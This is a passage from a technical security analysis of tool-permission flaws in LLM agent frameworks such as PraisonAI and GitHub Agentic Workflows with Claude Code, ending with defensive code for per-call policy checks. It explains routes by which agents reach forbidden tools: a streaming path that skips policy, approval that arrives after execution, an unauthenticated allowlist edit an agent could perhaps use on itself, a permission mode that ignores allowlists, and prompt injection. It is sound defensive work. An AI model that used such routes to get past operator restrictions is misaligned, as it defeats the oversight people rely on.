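OSV's *CVE-2026-44339* (2026) lists the flaw under CWE-470, which covers programs that let outside input choose which code to run. That category describes the lookup well, but a search for agent flaws under CWE-863 won't return this flaw or the two in Hermes Agent.

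The advisory lists the fixed versions but does not describe the code change. To check the fix, operators can test whether an agent can still call a function in the main script or a registered tool it has not declared. Both tests are needed because a patch that removed only the last two steps of the lookup would still let every agent use the whole registry.

PraisonAI broke the requirement to have a single resolver, the code that turns tool names into functions, which searches only the tools the agent may use. With such a resolver, an agent with an empty list would have nothing to call. The resolver depends on a correct list, however, so it would not have stopped the late additions in AstrBot or OpenClaw. Stopping those requires a check against the policy itself.

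### Streaming skipped the dangerous-tool policy

A PraisonAI recipe is a packaged workflow with a file that declares which tools it needs. By default, PraisonAI refuses to run a recipe that declares certain dangerous tools, such as `execute_command`, which runs shell commands. The caller can override this with `allow_dangerous_tools=True`. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3520* (2026), the ordinary way of running a recipe applied this policy, but the streaming way, which reports progress while the recipe runs, did not:

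```python
def run(recipe, allow_dangerous=False):
    if not allow_dangerous:
        check_tool_policy(recipe)
    return execute(recipe)

def run_stream(recipe, allow_dangerous=False):
    return execute(recipe)
```

Adding `--stream` to a command removed a restriction, though the flag should change only how the output arrives. A recipe's author could also mark `execute_command` as approved within the workflow, so a later request for approval would not necessarily have stopped the call.

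The researcher demonstrated the bypass in two parts. The first replaced the execution function to show that `run_stream` reached it without a policy check. The second ran a harmless command directly, using the tool and approval settings from the same recipe. Neither part used a model, so the demonstration does not show how reliably a real agent would make the call.

The flaw, GHSA-v847-hxxw-3pxg, affects versions 4.5.87 to 4.6.58 and scores 7.8. Earlier versions may also be affected, but the researcher could not test the workflow in them because an unrelated error stopped it. The score is based on someone running an untrusted recipe on their own machine. The risk could be higher if an operator exposes the streaming interface to less trusted users, who could then start such a recipe remotely. PT Security's *PT-2026-61763* lists incorrect authorization among the flaw's weaknesses and gives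 its CVE number as CVE-2026-56838.

Every entry point must apply the same policy. OpenClaw had a similar problem when its code for normal runs and for compaction each assembled a tool list. The PraisonAI advisory recommends moving the checks into a shared helper and adding tests that send the same forbidden recipe through both entry points.

A shared helper would still enforce only what it checks. In a related flaw, GitLab's *GHSA-7qw2-w5rc-37x2*, the policy checked only the tools a recipe declared, so a recipe could use the shell tool without declaring it. The project fixed that in version 4.6.61. Checking each tool's name as it ran would have caught both flaws, regardless of the entry point or what the recipe declared.

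### A denial that arrived after the tool had run

PraisonAI's TypeScript package has an agent loop with a callback, `onToolCall`, that developers can use to approve or deny each tool call. The documentation's example asks a user for approval and returns the answer. Corgea's *npm PraisonAI AgentLoop onToolCall approval runs after tool execution* shows that the loop asked too late. In simplified form:

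```typescript
const result = await generateText({ messages, tools });  // tools run here
for (const call of result.toolCalls) {
  if (!(await onToolCall(call))) {
    finishReason = "tool_rejected";
    break;
  }
}
```

The loop relies on AI SDK, a separate library whose `generateText` function calls the model and runs any tool that has an `execute` function. By the time `onToolCall` received the request, the tool had already finished. If the model requested three tools in one step, all three could run before the user saw the first question, and denying it would end the loop before the user saw the other two.

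The status `tool_rejected` made this worse because it indicated to the developer that the tool had not run. If a manager denies a payment, sees the rejection, and then pays the correct amount by hand, the supplier receives both payments. Operators who used this loop can search their logs for steps that contain both `tool_rejected` and a result from the denied tool.

The researcher tested version 1.7.1 with a simulated AI SDK and a tool that added one to a counter. The callback denied the call, but the counter still went up. When the researcher withheld the `execute` function until after the decision, the same denial left the counter at zero. The simulation isolates PraisonAI's ordering mistake. It assumes that the real AI SDK runs tools automatically, which the SDK's documentation supports.

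CVE-2026-57137 affects versions 1.4.0 to 1.7.1 and has a severity score of 8.8. One fix is for the loop to send the model tool definitions without executable functions, ask for approval when the model returns a call, and run the tool only if the call is approved. Another is to use AI SDK's own `needsApproval` setting, which pauses before execution. Both fixes require approval before the tool runs, because an approval callback that runs afterwards can only record what happened.

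### An approval list that needed no password

PraisonAI's gateway can ask a person to approve an agent's tool calls. Its approval allowlist contains tools that may run without this question. In CVE-2026-40149, anyone who could connect to a gateway with default settings could add tools to that list. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2901* (2026) traces the flaw to three pieces of code:

- The gateway's login check accepted every request when `auth_token` was `None`, which was the default.
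- The function that edited the allowlist relied on this check and accepted any tool name.
- The approval code consulted the allowlist first and immediately approved any tool on it.

Running without a token is convenient for someone trying the gateway on a laptop. By default the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, but any program on that machine can connect, including a compromised software package. According to the advisory, a separate flaw in how the gateway handled requests from web pages let any website reach it through the user's browser. An agent with a tool for sending web requests could perhaps have extended its own allowlist, much as OpenClaw's agents could once rewrite sensitive gateway settings.

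The project fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.9, in version 4.5.128. OSV's *CVE-2026-40149* (2026) dates the CVE record 9 April. The affected gateway kept its allowlist in memory and did not log changes to it, so restarting the program should clear unwanted entries but also destroy the evidence. An operator who suspects tampering should save a copy of the list before restarting.

The advisory proposes two repairs. The first is to always require a token for the approval functions, even on a developer's own machine. The second is to forbid adding five high-risk tool names, including `shell_exec` and `bash`. The token is the better choice because the list of names omits `execute_command`, the shell tool in the recipe flaw.

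A policy store needs at least as much protection as the tools it controls. Here, a check at dispatch would have read the altered list and approved the call. Even a legitimate entry permits a lot, since allowing `shell_exec` approves every later shell command. Corgea's page also mentions GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3, an approval flaw in PraisonAI's Python library. The runtime stored approvals by tool name and ignored the arguments, so approval to list a folder could also cover deleting it.

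## GitHub Agentic Workflows: an allowlist that the agent program ignored

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team run LLM agents on its code repository, for example to sort new issues or review changes. The operator describes the task and lists the agent's tools in a Markdown file. GitHub explains that a compiler turns this file into a workflow for GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs. A separate agent program then carries out the task. GitHub's *gh aw* lists five such programs: GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Google Gemini and Pi.

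In April 2026, issue 28046 in the project's repository reported that tool allowlists had no effect in workflows that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The compiler gave Claude Code an allowlist but also started it in a permission mode that does not apply allowlists. The agent could therefore use every tool that the workflow's MCP gateway offered.

### From the workflow file to the agent

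GitHub's documentation gives the example of a workflow that may use two tools from Notion, a note-taking service:

```yaml
mcp-servers:
  notion:
    container: "mcp/notion"
    allowed: ["search_pages", "get_page"]
```

The compiler passes this restriction to two programs. Claude Code receives the tool names in a flag called `--allowed-tools`. The MCP gateway, which sits between Claude Code and the MCP servers, receives them in its own configuration file. In version 0.68.3 of GitHub Agentic Workflows, the command that started Claude Code looked roughly like this:

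```
claude --permission-mode bypassPermissions \
  --allowed-tools mcp__notion__search_pages,mcp__notion__get_page
```

Suppose the Notion server also has a tool called `delete_page`. The allowlist in the second line of the command leaves it out, but the first line sets Claude Code to approve calls without asking, even for tools that aren't on the list.

### What Claude Code does with the list

Anthropic documents the order in which Claude Code checks a tool call:

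1. Hooks, which are the operator's own checking code, can deny the call.
2. Deny rules block any call they match.
3. Ask rules send the call to a person or program for confirmation.
4. The permission mode may approve the call.
5. Allow rules, including those from `--allowed-tools`, may approve it.
6. A callback supplied by the developer decides any call that is still open.

In `bypassPermissions` mode, step 4 approves almost everything, so the allow rules in step 5 make no difference. Anthropic's *permission modes* states that "Allow rules have no effect in bypassPermissions."

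The name `--allowed-tools` is misleading. According to Anthropic, the flag lists tools that run without a permission prompt, while `--tools` restricts which tools are available. In an interactive session, the user can still approve calls to unlisted tools. In an automated workflow, no user is present to approve calls, so Claude Code denies those that need approval. The list then works as an allowlist for MCP tools, unless the permission mode approves the calls first.

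The following table applies Anthropic's rules to an automated run without hooks or a callback. It leaves out a few special cases, such as protected files.

| Tool call | `acceptEdits` | `bypassPermissions` | `dontAsk` |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool on the list | runs | runs | runs |
| MCP tool not on the list | denied | runs | denied |
| File edit in the working directory, edit tool not on the list | runs | runs | denied |
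| Any tool with a deny rule | denied | denied | denied |

Anthropic recommends `dontAsk` for agents that need strict limits, although some harmless calls, such as reading files in the working directory, still run without being on the allowlist.

Deny rules are the only part of the operator's tool lists that Claude Code enforces in all three modes. The developer xuwang tested this by running Claude Code with permission prompts switched off and a rule against the command `printf`, and Claude Code blocked the command. But a list of denied tools doesn't cover tools that a server adds later. A pattern can deny all MCP tools at once, but according to Anthropic, an allow rule can't make an exception to a denial. An operator therefore can't use these rules to deny every Notion tool except two.

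### How strong the report's evidence was

In the report's test of Claude Code 2.1.98, the agent's tool list contained all 22 tools that the gateway offered, including `get_teams` and `get_team_members`, which were not on the allowlist. A direct request to the gateway for one of these tools reached GitHub's API, which returned an error.

Neither observation shows that Claude Code would have approved the call. Anthropic says unlisted tools remain available in other modes too, so `get_teams` could have appeared in the agent's list even if Claude Code would have denied the call. The direct request didn't go through Claude Code, so it tested only the gateway. A better test would have been for the agent to call `get_teams` in `bypassPermissions` mode and again in `acceptEdits` mode.

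Anthropic's documentation supports the report's conclusion. It covers newer versions of Claude Code than the one tested, but the maintainers described the same behaviour in their reply to the report. Claude Code worked as documented, and the fault was that the compiler set the wrong mode. CWE-863 fits reasonably well because the system had an authorization check but configured it so that it never restricted anything.

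### The two team tools

The report's second finding was that the compiler's table of tools was out of date. GitHub's MCP server groups its tools into toolsets, so an operator can ask for `issues` without naming each tool in the group. Claude Code's allow rules have no such groups, so the compiler needs a table that translates each toolset into tool names. According to the report, version 0.2.19 of the `awmg-github` component added `get_teams` and `get_team_members`, but the table was not updated to match.

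The tools were older than the report suggests. mattdholloway (2025), in *Add get_teams and get_team_members tools*, merged them into GitHub's MCP server on 13 August 2025, eight months earlier. The version number 0.2.19 matches a release of the gateway, but GitHub's notes for that release describe a crash fix and some internal clean-up, with no new tools. The table may well have lacked the two tools, but if so, it had probably been out of date for months.

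It's also unclear whether the workflow's author meant to exclude the two tools. A GitHub guide lists both in the `context` toolset, which is on by default when a workflow names no toolsets. If the test workflow included `context`, its author had requested the tools as part of that group, and only the outdated table kept them off the allowlist. The report says that its read-only profile did not include them, but not whether the author or the compiler left them out. The main finding holds either way, because `bypassPermissions` would also have let through a tool that the author had deliberately excluded.

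### Tool lists that change after deployment

When an MCP server's tools change, the server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed`, which prompts the client to fetch the list again. Under the specification, a client is not supposed to trust a server's annotations, such as a read-only label, unless it trusts the server. But the specification does not require the client to check the new list against the operator's policy, so a client may merge the new tools unfiltered, as the toy `sync_tools` did.

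The notification could not have corrected the compiler's table. Claude Code fetches the current tools at the start of each run, so its list is up to date. The outdated copy is in the compiled workflow file, which isn't an MCP client and so receives no notifications. Someone has to update the compiler's table and recompile the workflow.

If the agent program enforces an outdated allowlist, new tools stay unavailable. In `bypassPermissions` mode, they work immediately.

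GitHub's guide recommends toolsets over individual tool names, partly because tool names may change between server versions and toolsets include new tools automatically. This saves maintenance, but as with Hermes Agent's toolsets, an update can extend an agent's permissions. Wildcards in Claude Code's allow rules have a similar effect. For example, `mcp__github__get_*` would have admitted both team tools without any change to the workflow. Operators who want to approve each new tool should list exact names, although an update may then occasionally break the workflow.

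The agent program also changes, because workflows install the latest version by default, according to GitHub's *AI Engines (aka Coding Agents)*. A new version can interpret the same settings differently. For instance, before Claude Code 2.1.302, some automated runs with no permission mode set could start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions. Such runs now start in Manual mode, which denies calls that need approval unless the operator has arranged for approval. A workflow that sets its mode explicitly avoids this change. Operators can also pin the agent program to one version, but they then have to install security fixes themselves.

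### What the maintainers changed

The report requested that the maintainers either have Claude Code enforce the allowlist, or document that it doesn't and enforce the restriction at the gateway instead. The maintainers did some of both.

Version 0.71.0, released on 23 April, replaced `bypassPermissions` with `acceptEdits`. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) describes this as moving away from a "deprecated flag" and mentions neither a security problem nor the report. The change's number, 28047, directly follows the report's, 28046, which suggests a connection. Anthropic still documents `bypassPermissions` as a supported mode.

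The same change added missing MCP servers to `--allowed-tools`. Their absence had no effect while Claude Code ignored the list, so nobody had much reason to notice it. Once Claude Code enforced the list, it would have blocked tools that the operator had allowed.

A later change to GitHub's docs explained that the compiler still selects `bypassPermissions` in one case, when a workflow gives the agent unrestricted use of Bash. Claude Code then ignores the allowlist. The settings `bash: "*"`, `bash: [":*"]` and `bash: null` all grant unrestricted use, though the last is easy to miss.

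GitHub argues that the allowlist adds little protection here because the agent can already run any command. This is partly right, since an agent with a shell may be able to contact the gateway directly, bypassing Claude Code's check. But a shell on the agent's machine doesn't automatically give access to a company's Notion pages. If only the Notion server has the password, the agent has to go through the gateway, which can still refuse `delete_page`.

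The documentation warns operators not to rely on `mcp-servers: allowed:` when Bash is unrestricted, but the next section says that the gateway enforces this setting in every mode. The warning probably refers only to the copy of the list that Claude Code receives.

Because the mode depended on the Bash setting, an operator who relaxed the Bash restrictions could also remove another restriction without knowing it. This could easily happen during routine maintenance. In April the gateway's own developers removed "restrictive" Bash allowlists from two of their workflows and labelled both changes as fixes. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 25 May acknowledges that the automatic choice "could silently disable" enforcement of the allowlist. The pre-release version 0.75.4 therefore added a setting, `engine.permission-mode`, that lets operators choose the mode themselves. Reviewers can now see the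 choice in the workflow file, but choosing `bypassPermissions` still turns the allowlist off.

Operators should upgrade beyond 0.71.0, because GitHub is retiring versions 0.68.4 to 0.71.3 over a billing bug. The report's tests used version 0.68.3, which falls just outside that range, so someone still using it could read the notice and see no reason to upgrade. After upgrading the compiler, operators also have to recompile each workflow, because the permission mode is part of the compiled workflow. They can then check the mode in the log of a Claude Code run, which records it at the start of the session.

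### The limits that remained

The gateway is a better place to enforce the allowlist because its check doesn't depend on the agent program's permission mode. However, according to the notes for gateway version 0.2.16, released on 7 April, earlier versions read the allowlist but never applied it. A Claude Code workflow that used an older gateway could therefore have two copies of the allowlist, neither of which would stop `delete_page`.

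Since that release, the gateway has hidden forbidden tools from the agent and refused calls to them before contacting the server. It checks authorization for each call by tool name, including calls that the agent makes from a shell, provided they go through the gateway.

The report's test used gateway version 0.2.19, which already had this check, yet the request for a team tool got through, most likely because the gateway had no specific list for GitHub's tools. The gateway allows every tool if the list is missing or empty, and since version 0.2.18 it has also accepted the wildcard `["*"]`. After an earlier change, the compiler wrote that wildcard when a workflow did not name individual GitHub tools. In that case, `--allowed-tools` was the only list that left out the team tools.

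The agent was able to call the tool, but its request for team data returned an error from GitHub's API, perhaps because the workflow's access token lacked permission to read that data. A token with broader permissions would have let the agent see which people belonged to which teams. That leak would be modest, though it could help someone write convincing fraudulent messages.

Agent jobs also have read-only access to GitHub by default. Changes normally go through separate jobs that validate them and have narrower permissions, so an unwanted GitHub tool could not easily alter the repository. This protection covers only changes to GitHub, so a Notion server with permission to delete pages could still delete them.

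The gateway can also reduce the risk of prompt injection by removing issues and comments by untrusted authors before the agent sees them, according to GitHub. GitHub says a minimum trust level applies automatically to public repositories. Operators can also limit which repositories the agent may read. These filters apply to content from GitHub, so hostile text on a Notion page could still reach the agent.

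## What the five cases share and where they differ

The five projects had six main flaws between them, if the two overlapping Hermes Agent records count as one.

| Flaw | Where the restriction sat | What undid it | Who could benefit | What the repair changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstrBot, persona filter | a filter on each request's tool list | helpers for optional features added their tools afterwards | chat users, and authors of text the agent reads | the list |
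| AstrBot, handoff | a permission wrapper around each tool | the sub-agent's set came from the unwrapped originals | members without administrator rights | the source of the list, which restored a check on each call |
| OpenClaw, bundled tools | a policy filter on core and plugin tools | bundled tools joined the list after the filter | authors of text the agent reads | the list |
| Hermes Agent, memory tool | a list of disabled toolsets | start-up code probably added the memory tools regardless | authors of text the agent reads | not documented |
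| PraisonAI, tool lookup | the agent's declared tools | the lookup also searched the registry and the main script | anyone who can influence the tool names a model writes | not documented, but the fault was at dispatch |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows, allowlist | a list passed to Claude Code | a permission mode that approved calls to unlisted tools | authors of text the agent reads | dispatch, through the permission mode |

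Where the list was wrong, the maintainers corrected it. Neither AstrBot's persona patch nor OpenClaw's April patch added a check at dispatch, although such a check would have stopped both flaws.

### Five causes

In the AstrBot persona and OpenClaw bundled-tool cases, the filter worked, but legitimate features added tools after it had run.

AstrBot's handoff code rebuilt a tool set from the raw registry and lost the permission wrappers. No filter on names could have restored them, and the flaw had nothing to do with order. A reviewer has to look for this cause in code that reads the registry directly, whereas the order mistake shows up in code that writes to the list.

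Hermes Agent probably added its memory tools unconditionally at start-up, though this is the least certain of the diagnoses. The result resembles that of the ordering mistake, but here the code lacked a condition, and checking the disabled list before adding the tools would have been enough to fix it.

PraisonAI's tool list was correct, but its dispatch code also resolved tool names that weren't on the list. Reviewing every line that writes to the list would therefore not have found the flaw.

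The GitHub Agentic Workflows compiler relied on Claude Code to enforce a tool restriction, but started it in a mode that did not enforce the restriction. Finding the fault required reading both the compiler's source and Claude Code's documentation, which come from different companies.

### Restricted at construction, widened later

Only half of the six flaws involve a restricted tool list that later code widened. This happened to the lists restricted by AstrBot's persona filter and OpenClaw's policy filter. Hermes Agent also fits if its start-up code added the memory tools after filtering. It doesn't fit if that code never passed the list of disabled tools to the filter, because then there was no restriction to widen.

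The other three cases do not fit this pattern. AstrBot's handoff created a new tool set without the permission checks, PraisonAI's list never grew, and Claude Code had the allowlist throughout but did not enforce it.

In the cases that fit, the framework added the tools later in the same preparation. AstrBot added them while building a request, OpenClaw while preparing a run, and Hermes Agent at start-up. None of these tool lists grew during a conversation because a server announced new tools, as the toy runtime's could. That failure remains plausible, but these cases are not evidence of how often it happens.

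The timing affects which tests work. Comparing the tool definitions sent to the model with the operator's policy would have revealed the three flaws that widened a list. It would have found nothing wrong with PraisonAI or with AstrBot's handoff, where the tool names matched the sub-agent's configuration. With Claude Code it could raise a false alarm, since unlisted tools can appear in the agent's list even when the permission mode would deny calls to them. A test that attempts a forbidden call through each route, as the least privileged user, covers all six flaws.

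### Which CWE label fits

The records for these flaws use five different CWE numbers. The issue that reported the GitHub Agentic Workflows flaw gives no label or score.

| Record | CWE label | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0, base | CVSS 4.0, with exploit maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstrBot, both flaws | 285 and 863 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Hermes Agent, both records | 266 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| OpenClaw, official CVE record | 863 | 5.4 | 2.3 | not rated |
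| OpenClaw, project's advisory | 862 | none | 4.8 | not rated |
| PraisonAI | 470 | 8.6 | none | none |

OpenClaw's advisory, which OSV reproduces, classifies the flaw as CWE-862 (Missing Authorization), while VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.20* (2026) classifies it as CWE-863 (Incorrect Authorization). Both are defensible. The program checked part of the agent's tool list against the policy but never checked the bundled tools, so the check was missing for those tools and incomplete for the list as a whole.

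MITRE's catalogue does not settle whether OpenClaw's flaw is a missing check (CWE-862) or an incorrect one (CWE-863). MITRE traces a missing check to a safeguard that the design left out, and an incorrect check to one that the design included but the code implemented badly. OpenClaw's design included a tool policy, which favours CWE-863. But nine of the thirteen real flaws listed as examples of CWE-863 also appear under CWE-862, including a gateway whose authorization settings allow everything by default.

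A label is most useful if it helps a developer find the right repair. By that standard, CWE-862 suits OpenClaw better, because the filter contained no error and the patch applied it to tools that had never passed through it. CWE-862 also suits AstrBot's handoff, where the sub-agent's tools had no role check. CWE-863 fits AstrBot's persona flaw better, because the code overrode an existing decision to give the agent no tools. It also fits GitHub Agentic Workflows, which had an ineffective allowlist.

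For Hermes Agent, CWE-266 (Incorrect Privilege Assignment) and CWE-863 are both reasonable while the cause remains uncertain. PraisonAI's CWE-470 fits the lookup. Adding CWE-863 would cover the permission check, which by default allowed any undeclared name not classed as dangerous.

MITRE's *CWE-638*, Not Using Complete Mediation, comes closer to the general problem. It covers programs that do not check access every time someone uses a resource, which can cause trouble when that person's rights change. It is a subtype of CWE-862, and its entry recommends sending all access through a single interface that performs the checks. The definition best fits a cached tool list that outlives a policy change. It fits OpenClaw less well, because there the tool list changed while the policy stayed the same. Raters have hardly used the category, and GCVE's *Not Using Complete Mediation* lists two vulnerabilities,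 the more recent from December 2024.

A search for similar flaws should therefore combine several CWE numbers with words such as "tool policy" and "allowlist". Results also depend on the database. INCIBE lists AstrBot's persona flaw only under CWE-285 and gives the type of both Hermes Agent flaws as "Unavailable / Other".

### Why the scores differ

AstrBot, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw all score about 6 under CVSS 3.1 and about 2 under CVSS 4.0, but the low scores have different causes.

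Moving to CVSS version 4.0 lowers the scores for AstrBot and Hermes Agent from 6.3 to 5.3, and the exploit maturity rating lowers them further, to 2.1. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from FIRST, which maintains CVSS, keeps that rating in a separate threat group because it may change over time. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* labels a base score CVSS-B and a score that includes the threat group CVSS-BT, but few databases print these labels next to the number.

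OpenClaw's 2.3 is a base score, so the fair comparison is with AstrBot's base score of 5.3. Their CVSS 4.0 ratings differ in only two metrics. VulnCheck rated OpenClaw's availability impact as "none", compared with "low" for AstrBot, and its attack requirements as "present", compared with "none" for AstrBot. The difference in attack requirements probably explains most of the gap. That metric is new in version 4.0, and Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* explains that "present" means a target must meet specific conditions. OpenClaw's flaw required a bundled tool source and a policy that should have blocked one of that source's tools.

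The project's advisory states the same two conditions but rates attack requirements as "none". It also rates the attack as local, with some harm to other systems, whereas VulnCheck rated it as a network attack with no such harm. These differences produce a score of 4.8 in the advisory and 2.3 from VulnCheck. VulnCheck also prints "medium" beside the 2.3, although its own CVE record classes that score as low. The label presumably comes from the CVSS 3.1 score of 5.4.

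A single judgement about harm can affect a score more than the choice of CVSS version. VulnCheck also rated the flaw that let OpenClaw's agents rewrite protected gateway settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* lists that flaw at 6.0 under CVSS 4.0. Its ratings differ from those for the bundled tools only in integrity, which covers unauthorized changes to data. VulnCheck rated that harm as high for the settings and low for the bundled tools, which scored 2.3. A bundled tool that deploys software could deserve the higher rating too.

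PraisonAI's score of 8.6 is based on different assumptions. GitHub's *PraisonAI has unsafe tool resolution in `ToolExecutionMixin.execute_tool`* (2026) rates the flaw as exploitable without an account and seriously harmful to integrity. The lookup could reach any function in the main script, so the high rating for integrity impact is reasonable if the script contains a destructive function.

### Ordinary bugs or security flaws

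One can reasonably argue that most of these flaws deserve little weight. The operator chose and installed the tools that became available again despite the restrictions. The ratings for AstrBot, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw all assume an attacker who already has some access, and under OpenClaw's trust model, anyone who can message an agent already shares its authority. No record reports an attack. Tenable's *CVE-2026-44998* (2026) gives OpenClaw's flaw a 0.025% chance of being exploited within 30 days. OpenCVE lists AstrBot's persona flaw and one of the Hermes Agent flaws as below 1% and absent from the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Developers have also treated such mistakes as ordinary bugs, including one BillionClaw found in AstrBot, which was adding disabled search tools back.

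A trusted operator does not make everything the agent reads trustworthy. A web page can prompt a tool call even if its author has no account. OpenClaw's developers accept this. Their trust model describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", and OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* refers to a "model-to-operator trust boundary" around the gateway settings. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026), on another bypass of OpenClaw's owner-only rule, describes crossing a policy or allowlist boundary as an exception to the project's trust in operators and plugins.

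The need for an account also has a limited effect on the score. If AstrBot's attacker, who has an account, were instead a stranger without one who relied on a user asking the agent to open a page, the CVSS 4.0 base score would still be 5.3.

The absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that none occurred, because a call to a restored tool looks like any other call in a log. CISA's "Exploitation: none" for OpenClaw is even weaker evidence about what happened later, because the agency recorded it less than two hours after VulnCheck published the CVE record.

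Operators also relied on these restrictions when making other decisions. For example, an operator who believes a bot cannot search the web may let it read personnel files. CVSS has no rating for safeguards that an operator left out because another one seemed to work.

On balance, the reply is stronger for any agent that reads text from outside sources or serves users with different permissions. For a private agent that reads only its operator's own files, "ordinary bug" is a fair description.

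### What decides it in a given deployment

An operator can start by asking who writes the text that reaches the agent. A developer's agent that reads only that developer's notes is unlikely to encounter a prompt injection, so an unwanted tool mostly creates a risk of mistakes. A help-desk agent is more exposed to injection because it constantly reads messages from strangers. AstrBot's handoff flaw needed no injection, so its operator should ask whether there are any members who ought not to use the admin-only tools.

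What the forbidden tool can do with its credentials matters just as much. The help-desk agent might quote the wrong manual if it regained access to `search_docs`, but it could pay a stranger if it regained access to `issue_refund`. Assessing this risk for PraisonAI means checking the main script and its imports as well as the registry.

Another control may still stop the call. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows assuming that an adversary may abuse legitimate channels, and it treats the MCP gateway as a trusted component. If the gateway has its own list of permitted tools, Claude Code's failure to apply the allowlist matters little. Without such a list, the failure removes the restriction, and for workflows with unrestricted Bash GitHub calls the gateway's filter the "sole effective tool boundary". Narrow credentials can have a similar effect. If the payment service rejects refunds above 20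 dollars from this agent's account, that limit holds even when every restriction inside the runtime has failed.

An organisation can account for these facts with the environmental metrics in FIRST's CVSS, which adjust a score for its own security controls and the importance of the affected system. The published records for these flaws leave that adjustment to the operator, so the help desk and the private developer should arrive at different scores from the same published one.

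## How to enforce tool policy at the point of each call

A runtime can enforce its tool policy at each call if every tool execution passes through one function, and that function checks the policy before it runs anything. The procedure has six steps:

1. Route every execution through a single dispatch function.
2. Resolve the name in the tool call to a stable identity, made up of the tool's source and its name within that source.
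3. Load the policy in force now.
4. Check whether the policy allows this tool for the user and for every agent involved.
5. Deny the call if an entry is missing or any step fails.
6. Log the decision, and only then run the tool.

The following invented code does this for the toy runtime, whose agent `helper` regained a shell after a sync:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass
from enum import Enum

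class Grant(Enum):
    NONE = "none"
    ALL = "all"

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class ToolId:
    source: str       # label from the operator's configuration
    name: str

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Caller:
    user: str
    agents: tuple     # the main agent first, then each sub-agent

class Denied(Exception):
    pass

def covers(grant, tool):
    if isinstance(grant, frozenset):
        return tool in grant
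    return grant is Grant.ALL         # anything else means no

def allowed(policy, caller, tool):
    grants = [policy.users.get(caller.user)]
    grants += [policy.agents.get(name) for name in caller.agents]
    return len(grants) > 1 and all(covers(g, tool) for g in grants)

def dispatch(caller, call):
    tool = version = None
    try:
        tool = ALIASES[call.name]
        policy = POLICIES.current()
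        version = policy.version
        if not allowed(policy, caller, tool):
            raise Denied("policy")
        function = FUNCTIONS[tool]
        AUDIT.write("allow", caller, call.name, tool, version)
    except Exception as error:
        AUDIT.write("deny", caller, call.name, tool, version, repr(error))
        raise Denied("This tool is not available.") from None
    return function(**call.args)
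```

`ALIASES` maps each name the model may use for a tool to that tool's identity, and `FUNCTIONS` maps the identity to the code that runs. `POLICIES.current()` returns a read-only copy of the current policy, and `AUDIT` writes the log. If a faulty sync offers `helper` the shell again and the model requests `builtin__run_shell`, `dispatch` finds the tool but no permission for it, so it logs the denial and raises an error. The runtime then sends the model a short message instead of a result.

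### What each step costs

The first step usually takes the most work. Streaming, scheduled jobs and sub-agents may each have their own code for running tools, and developers have to change all of it to call `dispatch`. In PraisonAI, for example, streamed recipes skipped a check that ordinary runs applied.

Retries are easy to overlook, and they can skip the policy check. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server may now answer a tool call by asking for more information, and the client then resends the original call with the answers. A client also has to send a new request if the response stream breaks. If the MCP client library sends these requests automatically, below `dispatch`, they go out without a new check, perhaps an hour after the original call if someone had to confirm something. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends authorizing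 every privileged action afresh, especially after handoffs, delays and retries.

The second step prevents mix-ups between tools with the same name. *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a bug report about the code editor Cursor, describes a user who had connected GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian, which both offered a tool named `get_file_contents`. Calls meant for Obsidian went to GitHub's tool, which reported that `owner` was missing. The code should also compare tool names exactly, since Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends treating them as case-sensitive.

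Source labels make policies longer, and if someone relabels a server, its tools stop working until the operator updates the policy. A tool's identity also doesn't guarantee that its behavior stays the same, because a server's owner can change the code behind `search` without renaming the tool. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* therefore recommends pinning the version of each approved tool.

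Loading the current policy takes almost no time if it is in local memory. A remote policy service adds a network round trip to every call. Caching the answer avoids that, but a withdrawn permission then keeps working until the cache expires. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) suggests recording the longest acceptable delay for each delegation, with short-lived grants and a live check for high-risk tools. An operator might cache permission for `search_docs` for a minute but never cache it for `issue_refund`.

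The fourth step combines separate permissions for users and agents, so it can't express a rule such as "Ann may issue refunds, but only through the billing agent". That would need a table with an entry for each combination of user and agent. The runtime has to fill in `caller` from the login session and its own record of handoffs, never from text the model wrote or a flag in the request. The condition `len(grants) > 1` rejects a caller with no agents, which would otherwise need only the user's permission.

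If calls are denied on errors, an outage of the policy store stops the agent, and a help desk could not even look up an order. An operator may reasonably keep using the last known policy for harmless lookups, but should write that exception into the policy, where reviewers can find it, rather than into an error handler.

The model also needs a response to a denied call. *MetaPermit* (2026), a proposed access-control system for agents, returns the denial to the agent as a tool result, with feedback on the decision. This helps an honest agent choose another approach. The code here gives the same message for forbidden and unknown tools, so that an attacker using prompt injection can't learn from the replies which tools exist. As a result, the agent may explain the denial poorly to its user, and the operator has to look up the real reason in the log.

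`dispatch` writes the log entry before it runs the tool, so a tool can't run if the log is unavailable. A second entry should record the outcome. Surapani and colleagues recommend logging the task, the chain of delegation at the time of the call, the inputs with sensitive fields removed, the outputs and the rule that determined whether the call was allowed. They also point out that the log is a valuable target because it can contain personal data and credential details. The agent should have no tool that can edit the log.

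### Keep filtering the list offered to the model

The runtime should still offer the model only permitted tools, and it can use the same function to select them:

```python
def offered(caller):
    policy = POLICIES.current()
    return [alias for alias, tool in ALIASES.items()
            if allowed(policy, caller, tool)]
```

Filtering the tool list saves space, prevents mistaken calls, and makes denials informative. If the model receives only permitted tools, a denied call means that the policy changed after the runtime built the list, the model made up a tool name, a prompt injection supplied one, or other code added a tool. All four are worth investigating. Without the filter, the log would fill with denials of tools that the runtime had offered.

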